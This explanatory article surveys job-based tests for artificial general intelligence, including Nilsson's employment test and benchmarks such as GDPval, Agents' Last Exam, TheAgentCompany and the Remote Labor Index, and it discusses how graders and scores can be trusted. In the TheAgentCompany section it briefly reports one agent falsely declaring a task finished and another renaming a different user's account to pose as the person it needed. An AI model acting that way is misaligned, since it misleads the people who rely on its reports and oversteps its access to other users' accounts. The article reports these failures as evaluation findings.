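# Testing for artificial general intelligence with professional work: software engineering, computational science and educational content

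## Why use jobs to test for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches capable humans across most intellectual work. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but its programmers would have had to rework it substantially before it could do anything else. Researchers don't agree on how to tell when a system has become general. When executives at Nvidia and OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the claim with the tests proposed over the decades and found that none is generally accepted.

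Some tests for general intelligence give an AI system the work of a skilled professional and judge the result as an employer would. People already pay for this work, so they have a practical reason to care whether it is good, and the system can be compared with skilled humans. However, a job is large and messy, and a test can include only a small part of it.

### Definitions that rest on work

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed the "employment test" in a 2005 magazine article. AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. His sample of job titles, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes "Computer Programmer" alongside dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper and marriage counselor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would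 ever automate all of those jobs, and answered that humans do all of them, so human-level AI must be able to as well. Nilsson (2008), in the lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, presented the employment test alongside the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation.

Nilsson required machines to be capable of automating the jobs, not to actually take them. *What is AGI?* (MIRI, 2013) notes that he settled for capability partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Employment statistics therefore cannot show whether machines have passed his test. He also wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each occupation. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues,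 2011) quotes his call for such systems and adopts it as a practical goal for the field.

The best-known definition of this type belongs to a company. In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). It is stricter than Nilsson's test in one respect, since the machine must beat humans and not just do the job acceptably. It also changes the unit of counting from jobs to economic value. (OpenAI itself now leans on the definition less. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats that the company's mission is to make AGI benefit everyone, but does not say what AGI is.)

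The result of a job-based test depends on whether it counts all jobs equally or weights them by money. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a variant by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes for a given job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for what he calls transformative AI is a pass in 50% of jobs, weighted by money. In an economy with ten occupations where programmers earn 60% of all wages, a system that could only program would score one job in ten on Nilsson's count but would meet Mann's threshold.

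The phrase "better than humans" also leaves choices open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, names three: which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one definition, common in expert surveys, that compares the machine with a typical human in most professions, and a more demanding one that compares it with domain experts and covers almost all remote cognitive work. MIRI faced the same problem when it tried to make Nilsson's test concrete. It suggested a list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, but conceded that probably no single human could pass them all. It argued that an unusually able person could pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training in that skill, and that a true AGI would train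 itself much faster.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes the "Turing-AGI Test", the most recent test of this kind and the most specific about procedure. The subject, either a computer system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work that the subject does not know about in advance. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call center operator and then takes calls, with feedback throughout. The computer system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

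Ng criticizes task-based benchmarks, which are fixed sets of work assignments with a stated scoring method. He argues that once such a set is public, AI teams end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge who can invent new assignments avoids both problems. The training period is also a good idea because it checks whether the system is educable in Nilsson's sense. But systems that face different judges and different jobs do not get comparable scores. Although a benchmark is weaker evidence of generality, other people can repeat it. Ng also does not say how many jobs a judge should try before declaring a pass.

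### Scoring abilities instead

The main alternative is to test cognitive abilities instead of jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. The ten broad abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

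On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, though both models are now old. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 points for reasoning about new problems, and none for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total because a system could score 90 and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory.

They deliberately exclude economic value from the definition because narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can earn a great deal of money without being generally intelligent. They acknowledge that, as a result, their score doesn't measure specialized professional know-how or directly predict automation. An employer therefore couldn't tell from a perfect score whether the system could finish an ordinary week's work.

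The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, also cautions that test designers built the tests of human psychology to tell people apart, or to judge whether a person is fit for a task, and that the results can mislead when the test taker is a machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine with a given score on the bar exam or the SAT may not be able to do what a person with the same score could. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying abilities rather than one fixed set of questions, and by recommending that testers rephrase questions to catch memorized answers. Mitchell's objection would apply fully to MIRI's vocational exams. It applies less to tests that use the actual work, since nobody has to infer job performance from an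 exam score.

A work test can miss how a system produced its result. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system covers a weakness with an unrelated strength. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread an entire codebase each time it starts. An employer who receives good work after two days has little reason to mind. Over several weeks the workaround should begin to fail, because Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it does not scale to tasks that need that much accumulated context. A work test will therefore detect missing memory only if its assignments run long enough.

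The two kinds of definition are connected. In *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020) linked 59 generic work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. A map like this can suggest why a system fails at a job, but it cannot show that a system with all the right abilities will succeed, because those abilities still have to be combined to produce finished work.

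### What "remote" leaves out

The meaning of AGI narrowed between Nilsson's list of jobs, which included dishwasher, and Ng's test, which happens entirely through a computer. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

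The restriction removes manual work, such as roofing and home nursing, and work where being present is part of the service, such as that of a tour guide or a security guard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that a test of intelligence loses nothing by leaving this work out, because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. The article disputes this argument on the grounds that it rebuts a claim no serious expert makes, that intelligence requires a human body.

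Restricting the test to remote jobs seems reasonable for intellectual work, provided that the conclusion is limited to work done at a computer. The definition in OpenAI's charter makes no exception for physical labor, so success at remote jobs alone cannot show that a system meets it. Even remote work covers an enormous range of activities. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* observes that studies of AI at work concentrate on a few activities, such as writing code, and names therapists, lawyers, salespeople, social workers and managers in a partial list of other occupations.

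### Why these three jobs

A software engineer working in a large existing codebase, a remote computational scientist and a maker of educational content can all do their entire job at a computer, so the same AI system can attempt all three jobs. These jobs are examples, not an established test battery. They are useful together because people find out whether the work is good in a different way for each job.

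The need to check AI's output seriously limits its use at work. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI first spread widely in uses where people could check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. The paper also predicts a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what humans have the resources to check. The three jobs differ in how easy their output is to check.

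The finished product of a software engineer's assignment is a change to a program. Other programs can check the change by running the code and comparing its behavior with what the engineer intended. The check may be incomplete, but it is quick and anyone can repeat it.

People often commission an analysis or a simulation from a computational scientist because they don't know the correct result. A grader can rerun the code and get the same number without learning whether it is correct.

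Educational content is difficult in a different way, because its purpose is to change what other people understand. A grader can confirm that a video on fractions contains no mistakes, but the video can still fail to teach. Finding out whether it worked requires evidence from learners, which takes time to collect.

The main reason to test with three unlike jobs instead of one is that together they would expose a system that does well only where automatic checks exist. An essay in Scientific American describes how its author and the AI researchers Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso set out to find a single replacement for the Turing test but soon turned to the idea of several, reasoning that no single test measures athletic ability either.

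Such a test evaluates an agent, an AI model that works through many steps by itself and uses tools such as a terminal, a browser or desktop software. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. It can greatly affect the result, so a claim that a model can do a job applies to the model and its scaffold together. The AGI Society cites two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the benchmark organizer's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

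### From sampled tasks to general intelligence

Written out in full, the argument that a job test relies on goes like this:

1. The agent completes a sample of assignments that represents the job.
2. The grades reflect the quality that an employer or client would see in the work.
3. The pass mark corresponds to the performance of a competent professional.
4. An agent that reaches the pass mark is therefore competent at the job.
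5. An agent that is competent at several dissimilar jobs is therefore generally intelligent.

Each line can be false even if the others are true. Self-contained assignments might leave out the meetings and partly remembered decisions that make the job hard. Graders might reward polish, or the pass mark might come from professionals who were in a hurry. Even without these problems, line 4 goes beyond the data, because an employee is also responsible for work that nobody thought to include in the sample.

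Skill and generality are separate dimensions. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but, on one view, already general. A high pass in three jobs measures skill only in those jobs. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that engineers assemble from many narrow programs, superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. If engineers built a separate scaffold by hand for each of the three jobs, a pass in all three would look much the same from outside as a pass by a general system.

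AI researchers have wrongly treated a single task as a test of general intelligence before. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but the machines that later succeeded could only play chess. MIRI gives the driverless car as a second example. Google got its early cars to work partly by mapping almost every road in advance, a shortcut that an AI scientist of the 1960s might never have imagined. Testing an agent on three very different jobs makes such shortcuts harder, because each job would need its own. Shortcuts would still be possible, and the most direct check would be to give the same agent, in the same scaffold, a fourth job that its developers had not heard about.

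## Turning a job into a set of test tasks

A job test starts with a list of what people in the job do. For American occupations, the US Department of Labor maintains such a list in its O*NET database, which divides each occupation into tasks and rates how important, relevant and frequent they are. To turn an entry such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" into an assignment, someone has to find a real case, supply the files, decide what a good result looks like and make sure that an outsider could do the work. Each of these steps can leave part of the job out of the test.

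### How OpenAI built GDPval

To build *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI chose sectors of the US economy, then occupations within them, then individual assignments. It selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it picked the mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total wages. To identify these occupations, it had an AI model, GPT-4o, label every O*NET task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by O*NET's ratings, so up to 40% of its work could happen away from a computer, where GDPval doesn't test it. This produced 44 occupations, including software developers, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

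People who do these jobs wrote the tasks. OpenAI required at least four years of experience (the average was 14) and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, after an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each expert drew on their own past work to write a request like one a manager or client might send, attached any files it needed, and supplied a finished deliverable. They also matched the request to O*NET's list, so the team could see which duties the tasks covered.

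Files from real work often contain information about real people. GDPval uses fictitious names for private individuals, and OpenAI removed details from the published tasks that could identify the experts who wrote them. OpenAI also left out tasks that require access to personal data, which excludes some ordinary office work.

At least three people then reviewed every task. One of them, from the same occupation, had to confirm that someone else in that occupation could complete it with the context provided. Otherwise, an agent that failed because a file was missing would look incompetent. AI models also screened the tasks, for example to flag any that looked like five minutes' work, but the experts made the final decisions.

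The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Half took a professional four hours or less, and the longest took 605 hours. The 220 tasks OpenAI published, five per occupation, cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks the team counted, or about 14%.

OpenAI keeps the other 1,100 GDPval tasks private. Once a task is public, it and its solution can end up in the material that developers train their models on, which is called contamination. A high score might then reflect memory instead of skill. Secrecy reduces this risk, but outsiders cannot check the hidden tasks for mistakes and have to trust OpenAI, whose own models take the test.

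### GDPval's first scores

To grade the public tasks, OpenAI recruited more experts from each occupation. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task. The graders could still sometimes guess the source, for example because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

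Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work that graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The figure was 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A single score combines these qualities, although a client who needs a correct figure would not accept a good layout instead.

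Some of the work that lost was still acceptable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% rated catastrophic. In another 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the AI's version.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether using a model would save an expert any time. Suppose the expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

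*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* its win rate and *H* the expert's own time for the task. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the experts, but after review and rework the overall speedup fell to 1.12 times. With GPT-4o the expert would have been slower than without any help. The estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be far higher than the cost of redoing a task.

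These scores are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. The scores are useful as a baseline but do not show what current systems can do. Patwardhan and colleagues say the benchmark has no upper limit because they could replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. The test would then stay difficult but would no longer measure whether AI matches a professional.

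### Tasks that a program can check

Expert grading is slow and expensive. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks whose results a program can usually check. The benchmark covers 55 sub-industries, derived from O*NET and the federal classification of occupations after excluding sectors whose main work is not digital. Experts submit projects they have already completed, typically ones that took days or weeks, along with the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a scoring method. Engineers set up each submission on a virtual computer with the software installed and do a trial run. A committee of experts then checks the reference answer and whether the scoring is too strict or too lenient.

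Scoring usually has two stages. For a file that controls a cutting machine, a program might first check that the tool won't collide with anything. If the file fails, the task scores zero. If it passes, the program measures how accurate the resulting shape is. Reviewers send back any proposal that relies entirely on asking an AI model whether the result looks right. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video clips, still need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

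Test tasks need a checkable result, which limits the work they can cover. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an unsuitable task because there is nothing objective to check the result against. Recreating an existing game is suitable because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. But this leaves out part of a game designer's job, which is deciding what the game should be. For educational content, the same rule would favor recreating an existing lesson over planning a new one.

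Agents' Last Exam is also less open than GDPval. Of its 1,490 task instances, 150 are public, 1,017 are private and 323 still awaited a final check when the paper came out. The organizers plan to move private tasks into the public set over time and retire old ones.

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents, had the best result, with full credit on 24.0% of the public tasks. Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code reached 22.0%. On the 38 hardest tasks, the main agents averaged below 1%. The scaffold also affected results, with Claude Opus 4.7 passing 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code but 20.4% in Cursor, another coding tool.

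Later scores are much higher. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders, lists results for the 122 public tasks of version 1.1 on its page *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate at 45.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro both pass 43.4% of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra, which passes 42.6%. Agents have probably improved a great deal, but the two sets of tasks differ and no model appears in both tables, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% comes from better agents. Both figures also come from public tasks, so the private pool does not protect them from contamination.

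An overall pass rate can also obscure large differences between jobs. In the June results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, computational mathematics was among the highest-scoring domains, while education scored lowest, with averages below 25%. Version 1.1 has 19 tasks in computing and mathematics and only two in education and information, so an agent could fail both and still rank first.

### Which work gets tested

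This imbalance is common. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks) to the US labor market. They used an AI model to match a sample of the tasks to O*NET's occupations and work activities. Human annotators checked 90 examples and agreed with about 90% of the matches.

The study found that the 43 benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. It estimated that management work is 88% digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve it. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3% of the examples. The benchmarks favor looking up information and working with computers, and they include very little interaction with other people. GDPval had the widest coverage, with about 48% of the work domains and 59% of the skills.

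Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to researchers' preference for work that is easy to describe in writing and easy to check. Good results on a dozen agent benchmarks might therefore show little more than skill at programming.

*Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) tried to automate the whole process, with an AI model writing the exam, the answer key and the grading program. Of 2,058 core O*NET tasks in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management, only 149 were suitable for automatic testing, or about 3–10% of the tasks in each occupational group. Computing and mathematics had the lowest share, at 3.9%, because so much of that work requires tools.

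The low figure applies to a very restricted type of test. The researchers kept only tasks that a model could do with text and data alone, without tools, and an AI model judged which tasks qualified. Agents' Last Exam shows that programs can check a much wider range of work when agents have real software to use. The restriction also distorted some of the remaining exams. Models averaged 12.9% on one of the hardest tasks, which was to calculate revenue and expenses "using financial accounting or spreadsheet software", but they had no spreadsheet to work with.

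Writing exams automatically also caused problems. OpenAI's o3 wrote an exam on fixing a faulty program that asked candidates to report whether their own fix had passed the tests. An automatic check caught this mistake, but del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler could not rule out similar errors in the exams they accepted. 16% of o3's exams passed all the checks, compared with 83% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model the researchers had used to develop the process.

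### What selection removes

Even a task from a real job loses part of the work when it becomes a test item. To make the test fair, the designer writes down everything the worker needs to know, but finding that out is often a large part of the assignment at work.

**Vague requests.** Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified. To test how much the detail helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report giving the shorter prompts to professionals, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a person would have done.

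GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people. The agent gets one request and returns one deliverable, and it can't ask what the client meant or show a draft. A software engineer who never asked questions would probably often build the wrong thing.

Most GDPval tasks fit into a working day, and the models' win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. Agents' Last Exam uses projects that took experts days or weeks. But the agent works on each project in isolation, in a run of at most five hours, so it never has to deal with the consequences of a decision it made a month earlier.

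A new employee gradually learns things about the organization that often nobody has written down, such as which database is unreliable and why the team abandoned an earlier design. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive knowledge of this kind or on an organization's proprietary software. An outside contractor would lack this knowledge just as an agent does, so a test without it is closer to freelance work than to a permanent job. The Remote Labor Index draws its tasks from completed freelance projects.

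These omissions probably make agents look more capable than they would be as employees. The size of the effect is unknown, and it could shrink if organizations change how they work to suit agents, for instance by writing more things down.

### Simulating the workplace

One remedy is to build the missing parts of the workplace. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) creates an imaginary software company with its own code repository, shared files, project tracker and chat system. An AI model plays the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. Some information the agent needs is not in the assignment, so it has to ask the right colleague.

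There are 175 tasks, each with a series of checkpoints. The best agent in the revised version of the paper, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. That result is old, but some of the failures are still instructive. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the person it needed to question on the chat system, so it changed a different user's name to that person's. Someone who saw only the final deliverable could easily miss behavior like this.

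Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours on the simulation, or roughly 17 hours per task. The tasks are less authentic than GDPval's, because the researchers wrote them from O*NET's list, their own experience and brainstorming with language models. They did not have the resources to have professionals attempt the same tasks, so nobody knows what a competent employee would score. Xu and colleagues warn against using the results to decide whether a whole job is at risk of automation.

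More recent benchmarks try to make the workplace less artificial:

- *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, set in 33 shared "worlds" of files and software.
- *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that TheAgentCompany resets its environment for each task and has no history of past operations. Its designers build the company before they write the tasks.
- *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) connects professional assignments so that experience from one can help with a later one. This comes closer to testing whether an agent learns on the job.
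- In *AutoBuddy* (2026), the agent sees messages and records from a simulated organization and has to work out for itself what needs doing.

These designs test skills that a self-contained assignment leaves out, but a simulated colleague is only as realistic as the model that plays it. Real colleagues forget things, go on holiday and disagree about priorities, so an agent's success with cooperative AI characters doesn't show that it can work with real people. A trial inside a real company would be better evidence, though other researchers could not repeat it exactly.

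### Weighting tasks by working time

A plain average of GDPval's public tasks counts every occupation equally, as Nilsson's test does. Within a single job, it makes more sense to weight each activity by its share of working time. If *t* is that share and *p* is the agent's success rate on that activity, the score over the tested work is the sum of *t* × *p* divided by the sum of *t*.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a software engineer divides the week as follows, and that the benchmark has no tasks for coordination with other people:

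| Activity | Share of time | AI success rate | Share × success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Reviewing | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Designing | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Coordinating | 20% | Not tested | Unknown |

The three known contributions add up to 0.58. They cover 80% of the engineer's time, so the score over tested work is 0.58 / 0.8 = 0.725. The score for the whole job ranges from 0.58, if the untested coordination work counts as failure, to 0.78, if the agent does that work perfectly. Only tests of coordination can narrow this range.

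An employer who wants help with coding, reviewing and designing can reasonably use the score of 0.725. Someone who claims the agent can replace the engineer has evidence for only 0.58. The same agent would score 0.9 on a benchmark with only coding tasks.

The shares of time are uncertain. O*NET rates how often people do a task, but a frequent task may take only a few minutes, so a test designer would need time records from engineers. The average is also a poor guide to success on whole projects. If a project needs a sound design, working code and a competent review, and success at each is independent of the others, the agent completes all three 27% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6).

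## Who grades the work, and how far the grades can be trusted

That calculation assumes the success rates were graded correctly. Before anyone can report that an agent succeeds at 90% of its coding, a grader has to decide which attempts were good enough. The grader can be a program, an expert with a checklist, an expert who compares two pieces of work, or another AI model. The choice of grader can change the score a great deal. In one experiment, an AI judge accepted nearly three times as much of a model's work as human graders did.

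### Programs and checklists

A program is the cheapest grader to run. It checks only what its author specified, such as the output of a function or the length of a video, and returns a pass, a fail or a measurement. Most of the cost is in writing the program first, and grading another thousand attempts then costs little more than the computing time.

Programmed checks can pass wrong work and fail correct work. Suppose an engineer has to write a function that converts meeting times between London and New York, and all the test dates fall in January. A function that ignores daylight saving time would pass every test but give wrong answers during the few weeks each year when only one of the cities has changed its clocks. A correct function could fail the same tests because it writes "9:00" and they accept only "09:00".

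A rubric is a list of separately scored requirements, and it can cover qualities that are hard to check with a program. The grader awards the deliverable points for each item, and the result is usually the share of points earned. An expert has to write a new rubric for every assignment, but developers can see from the itemized scores where the agent went wrong.

The weakness of a rubric is that it adds up points for separate requirements, so work can score well while missing something essential. A floor plan that meets nine out of ten equally weighted requirements scores 90%, even if the missing one is a bathroom door and the client can't use the plan without it. The rubric's author can make the door compulsory, but only if they think to do so.

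Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried grading freelance projects with detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable, especially a design, could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards. They instead asked graders to judge each piece of work as a whole.

### How the Remote Labor Index grades freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Most of the projects come from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work, ruled out 21, and advertised for freelancers in the rest. They recruited 358 people, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the platform, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They added some work from elsewhere, with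 the creators' permission. Several rounds of review left 240 projects in 23 categories, including video, computer-aided design, architecture, game development and data analysis.

Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to the freelancers. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

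RLI's exclusions affect how well its score serves as evidence about a job. It has no projects that require teamwork or conversations with a client, which rules out tutoring. It leaves out back-end development, which is work on software that runs on a server, because graders can't easily inspect it in a web browser. It also leaves out content writing, on the grounds that AI systems could already do many of those projects. Leaving out writing makes the benchmark harder for AI systems than the freelance market it came from.

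A grader sees the brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable and the AI's, in a web-based viewer that can open dozens of file types. The grader then writes a justification and picks one of three grades:

1. The AI's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
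3. The AI's work meets the standard for grade 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

Three people grade independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

The "reasonable client" is there to keep personal taste out of the grades. A grader who dislikes a logo has to ask whether a sensible customer would still pay for it. The professional's deliverable also sets a tolerance for mistakes. If it has a small flaw or lacks something inessential, graders forgive the same in the AI's version. This is a sensible standard for one-off commissions, but the graders are trained workers and subject experts who have to imagine the client. An employer may also want more than a series of acceptable deliverables. When the research organization Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met its standard for an employee, according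 to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

RLI's graders know which deliverable came from the AI, whereas GDPval's experts ranked unlabeled work. The RLI graders' training also covers common AI mistakes, such as unreadable text in images. That probably helps them find real faults, but it could also make them stricter with the AI than with a person.

Most of the 2025 agents' work failed in ways that a client would notice quickly. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that graders described in about 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A deliverable could have more than one problem. One agent submitted an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and in another project a house looked different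 from one 3D view to the next. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* describes an agent that was asked to change the cut of the diamond in a photographed ring. The agent ignored the photograph and submitted two amateurish generated images, each of a different ring.

A program could have caught some of these failures, since it can easily check whether a file opens or how long a video lasts. But the largest category is poor quality, which programmed checks are worst at detecting.

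Human grading at this level is slow. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, with evaluators asked to take no more than 20, and each project needed two or three evaluations to reach a majority. At that rate, grading one agent on all 240 projects takes between 90 and 140 hours. According to the benchmark's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the time and expense make it difficult to test new agents often.

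Even so, 11.4 minutes is a short time to grade work that took a professional a day or more, and GDPval's experts spent far longer on each comparison. It was probably enough in 2025, because graders could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. It may not be enough when an agent's mistakes are subtle, and Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation times to rise as agents' work improves.

### What agreement between graders establishes

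Mazeika and colleagues report that RLI's graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the AI's work was acceptable. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of reliability because nearly all the work failed.

Two graders who never opened the files and each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random, the same share that the best agent achieved in 2025, would agree about 95% of the time. They would both reject a deliverable 95.06% of the time (0.975 × 0.975) and both accept it 0.06% of the time (0.025 × 0.025).

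Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for this:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If individual graders accepted 2.5% of the work, RLI's kappa would be slightly below zero. If they accepted 5%, and the majority vote and later checks removed half of those, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa would be about 0.4. So 94.4% agreement is compatible with graders who can recognize good work fairly well and with graders who can't recognize it at all. The same 94.4% would be impressive for an agent that passes 41% of projects, because chance agreement would then be only about 52%.

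The team's own checks are better evidence. The researchers reexamined every deliverable that graders had accepted, which was feasible because there were so few. Two of them also regraded AI work from 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections, which rules out a wrongful rejection rate above 5.8% at 95% confidence. That is reassuring, but if graders had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the best agent's failures, its true automation rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but 50 projects are too few to rule it out.

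Agreement is also weak evidence that the graders' shared standard is the right one. The team revised the instructions and audited graders until they agreed at least 85% of the time on a subset of projects, and the 94.4% figure came from the final version of the instructions. Training graders to apply one standard makes them consistent, but if that standard omits something clients care about, all three graders will miss it. Researchers could test for this by asking the clients who originally paid for the projects whether they would have accepted the AI's work.

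### Pairwise comparisons and Elo scores

When almost every agent fails almost every project, the automation rate can't show which agent came closest to succeeding. RLI therefore also uses pairwise comparisons. A grader sees two AI deliverables for the same project, with the professional's version as a reference, and judges which is closer to being acceptable and which has the higher overall quality. The comparison uses the quality judgment if both deliverables are acceptable and the acceptability judgment otherwise.

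Mazeika and colleagues turn these judgments into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. A system that trails its opponent by *D* points has the following chance of winning a comparison, with a tie counted as half a win:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

RLI sets the human professional's score at 1,000. For a system at 900, *D* is 100, so 10^(100/400) is about 1.78 and *P* is 1/2.78, which means the system would win about 36% of its comparisons with the human. At 400 points below the human, the odds are 10 to 1 against the system, or a 9% chance of winning.

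The scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit, a statistical procedure that finds the ratings that best match all the comparisons together, so the prediction for any one pair can differ from the actual result. Manus, the agent with the highest automation rate in 2025, had an Elo score of 509. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a 5.6% chance of beating the human, but graders accepted only 2.5% of its work. An Elo score far below the human's is therefore a poor substitute for counting the projects an agent completes.

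The two measures can also rank agents differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1% of the projects and ChatGPT agent 1.3%, yet ChatGPT agent had the higher Elo score, 454 to 441. Its failures may have been less bad, but gaps this small could also be due to chance.

Comparing two AI deliverables is harder than rejecting one. Each comparison took graders 17.4 minutes on average. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three options (first, second or tie). Only 5.9% of the time did one grader prefer the first deliverable and another the second. Most disagreements were between a preference and a tie.

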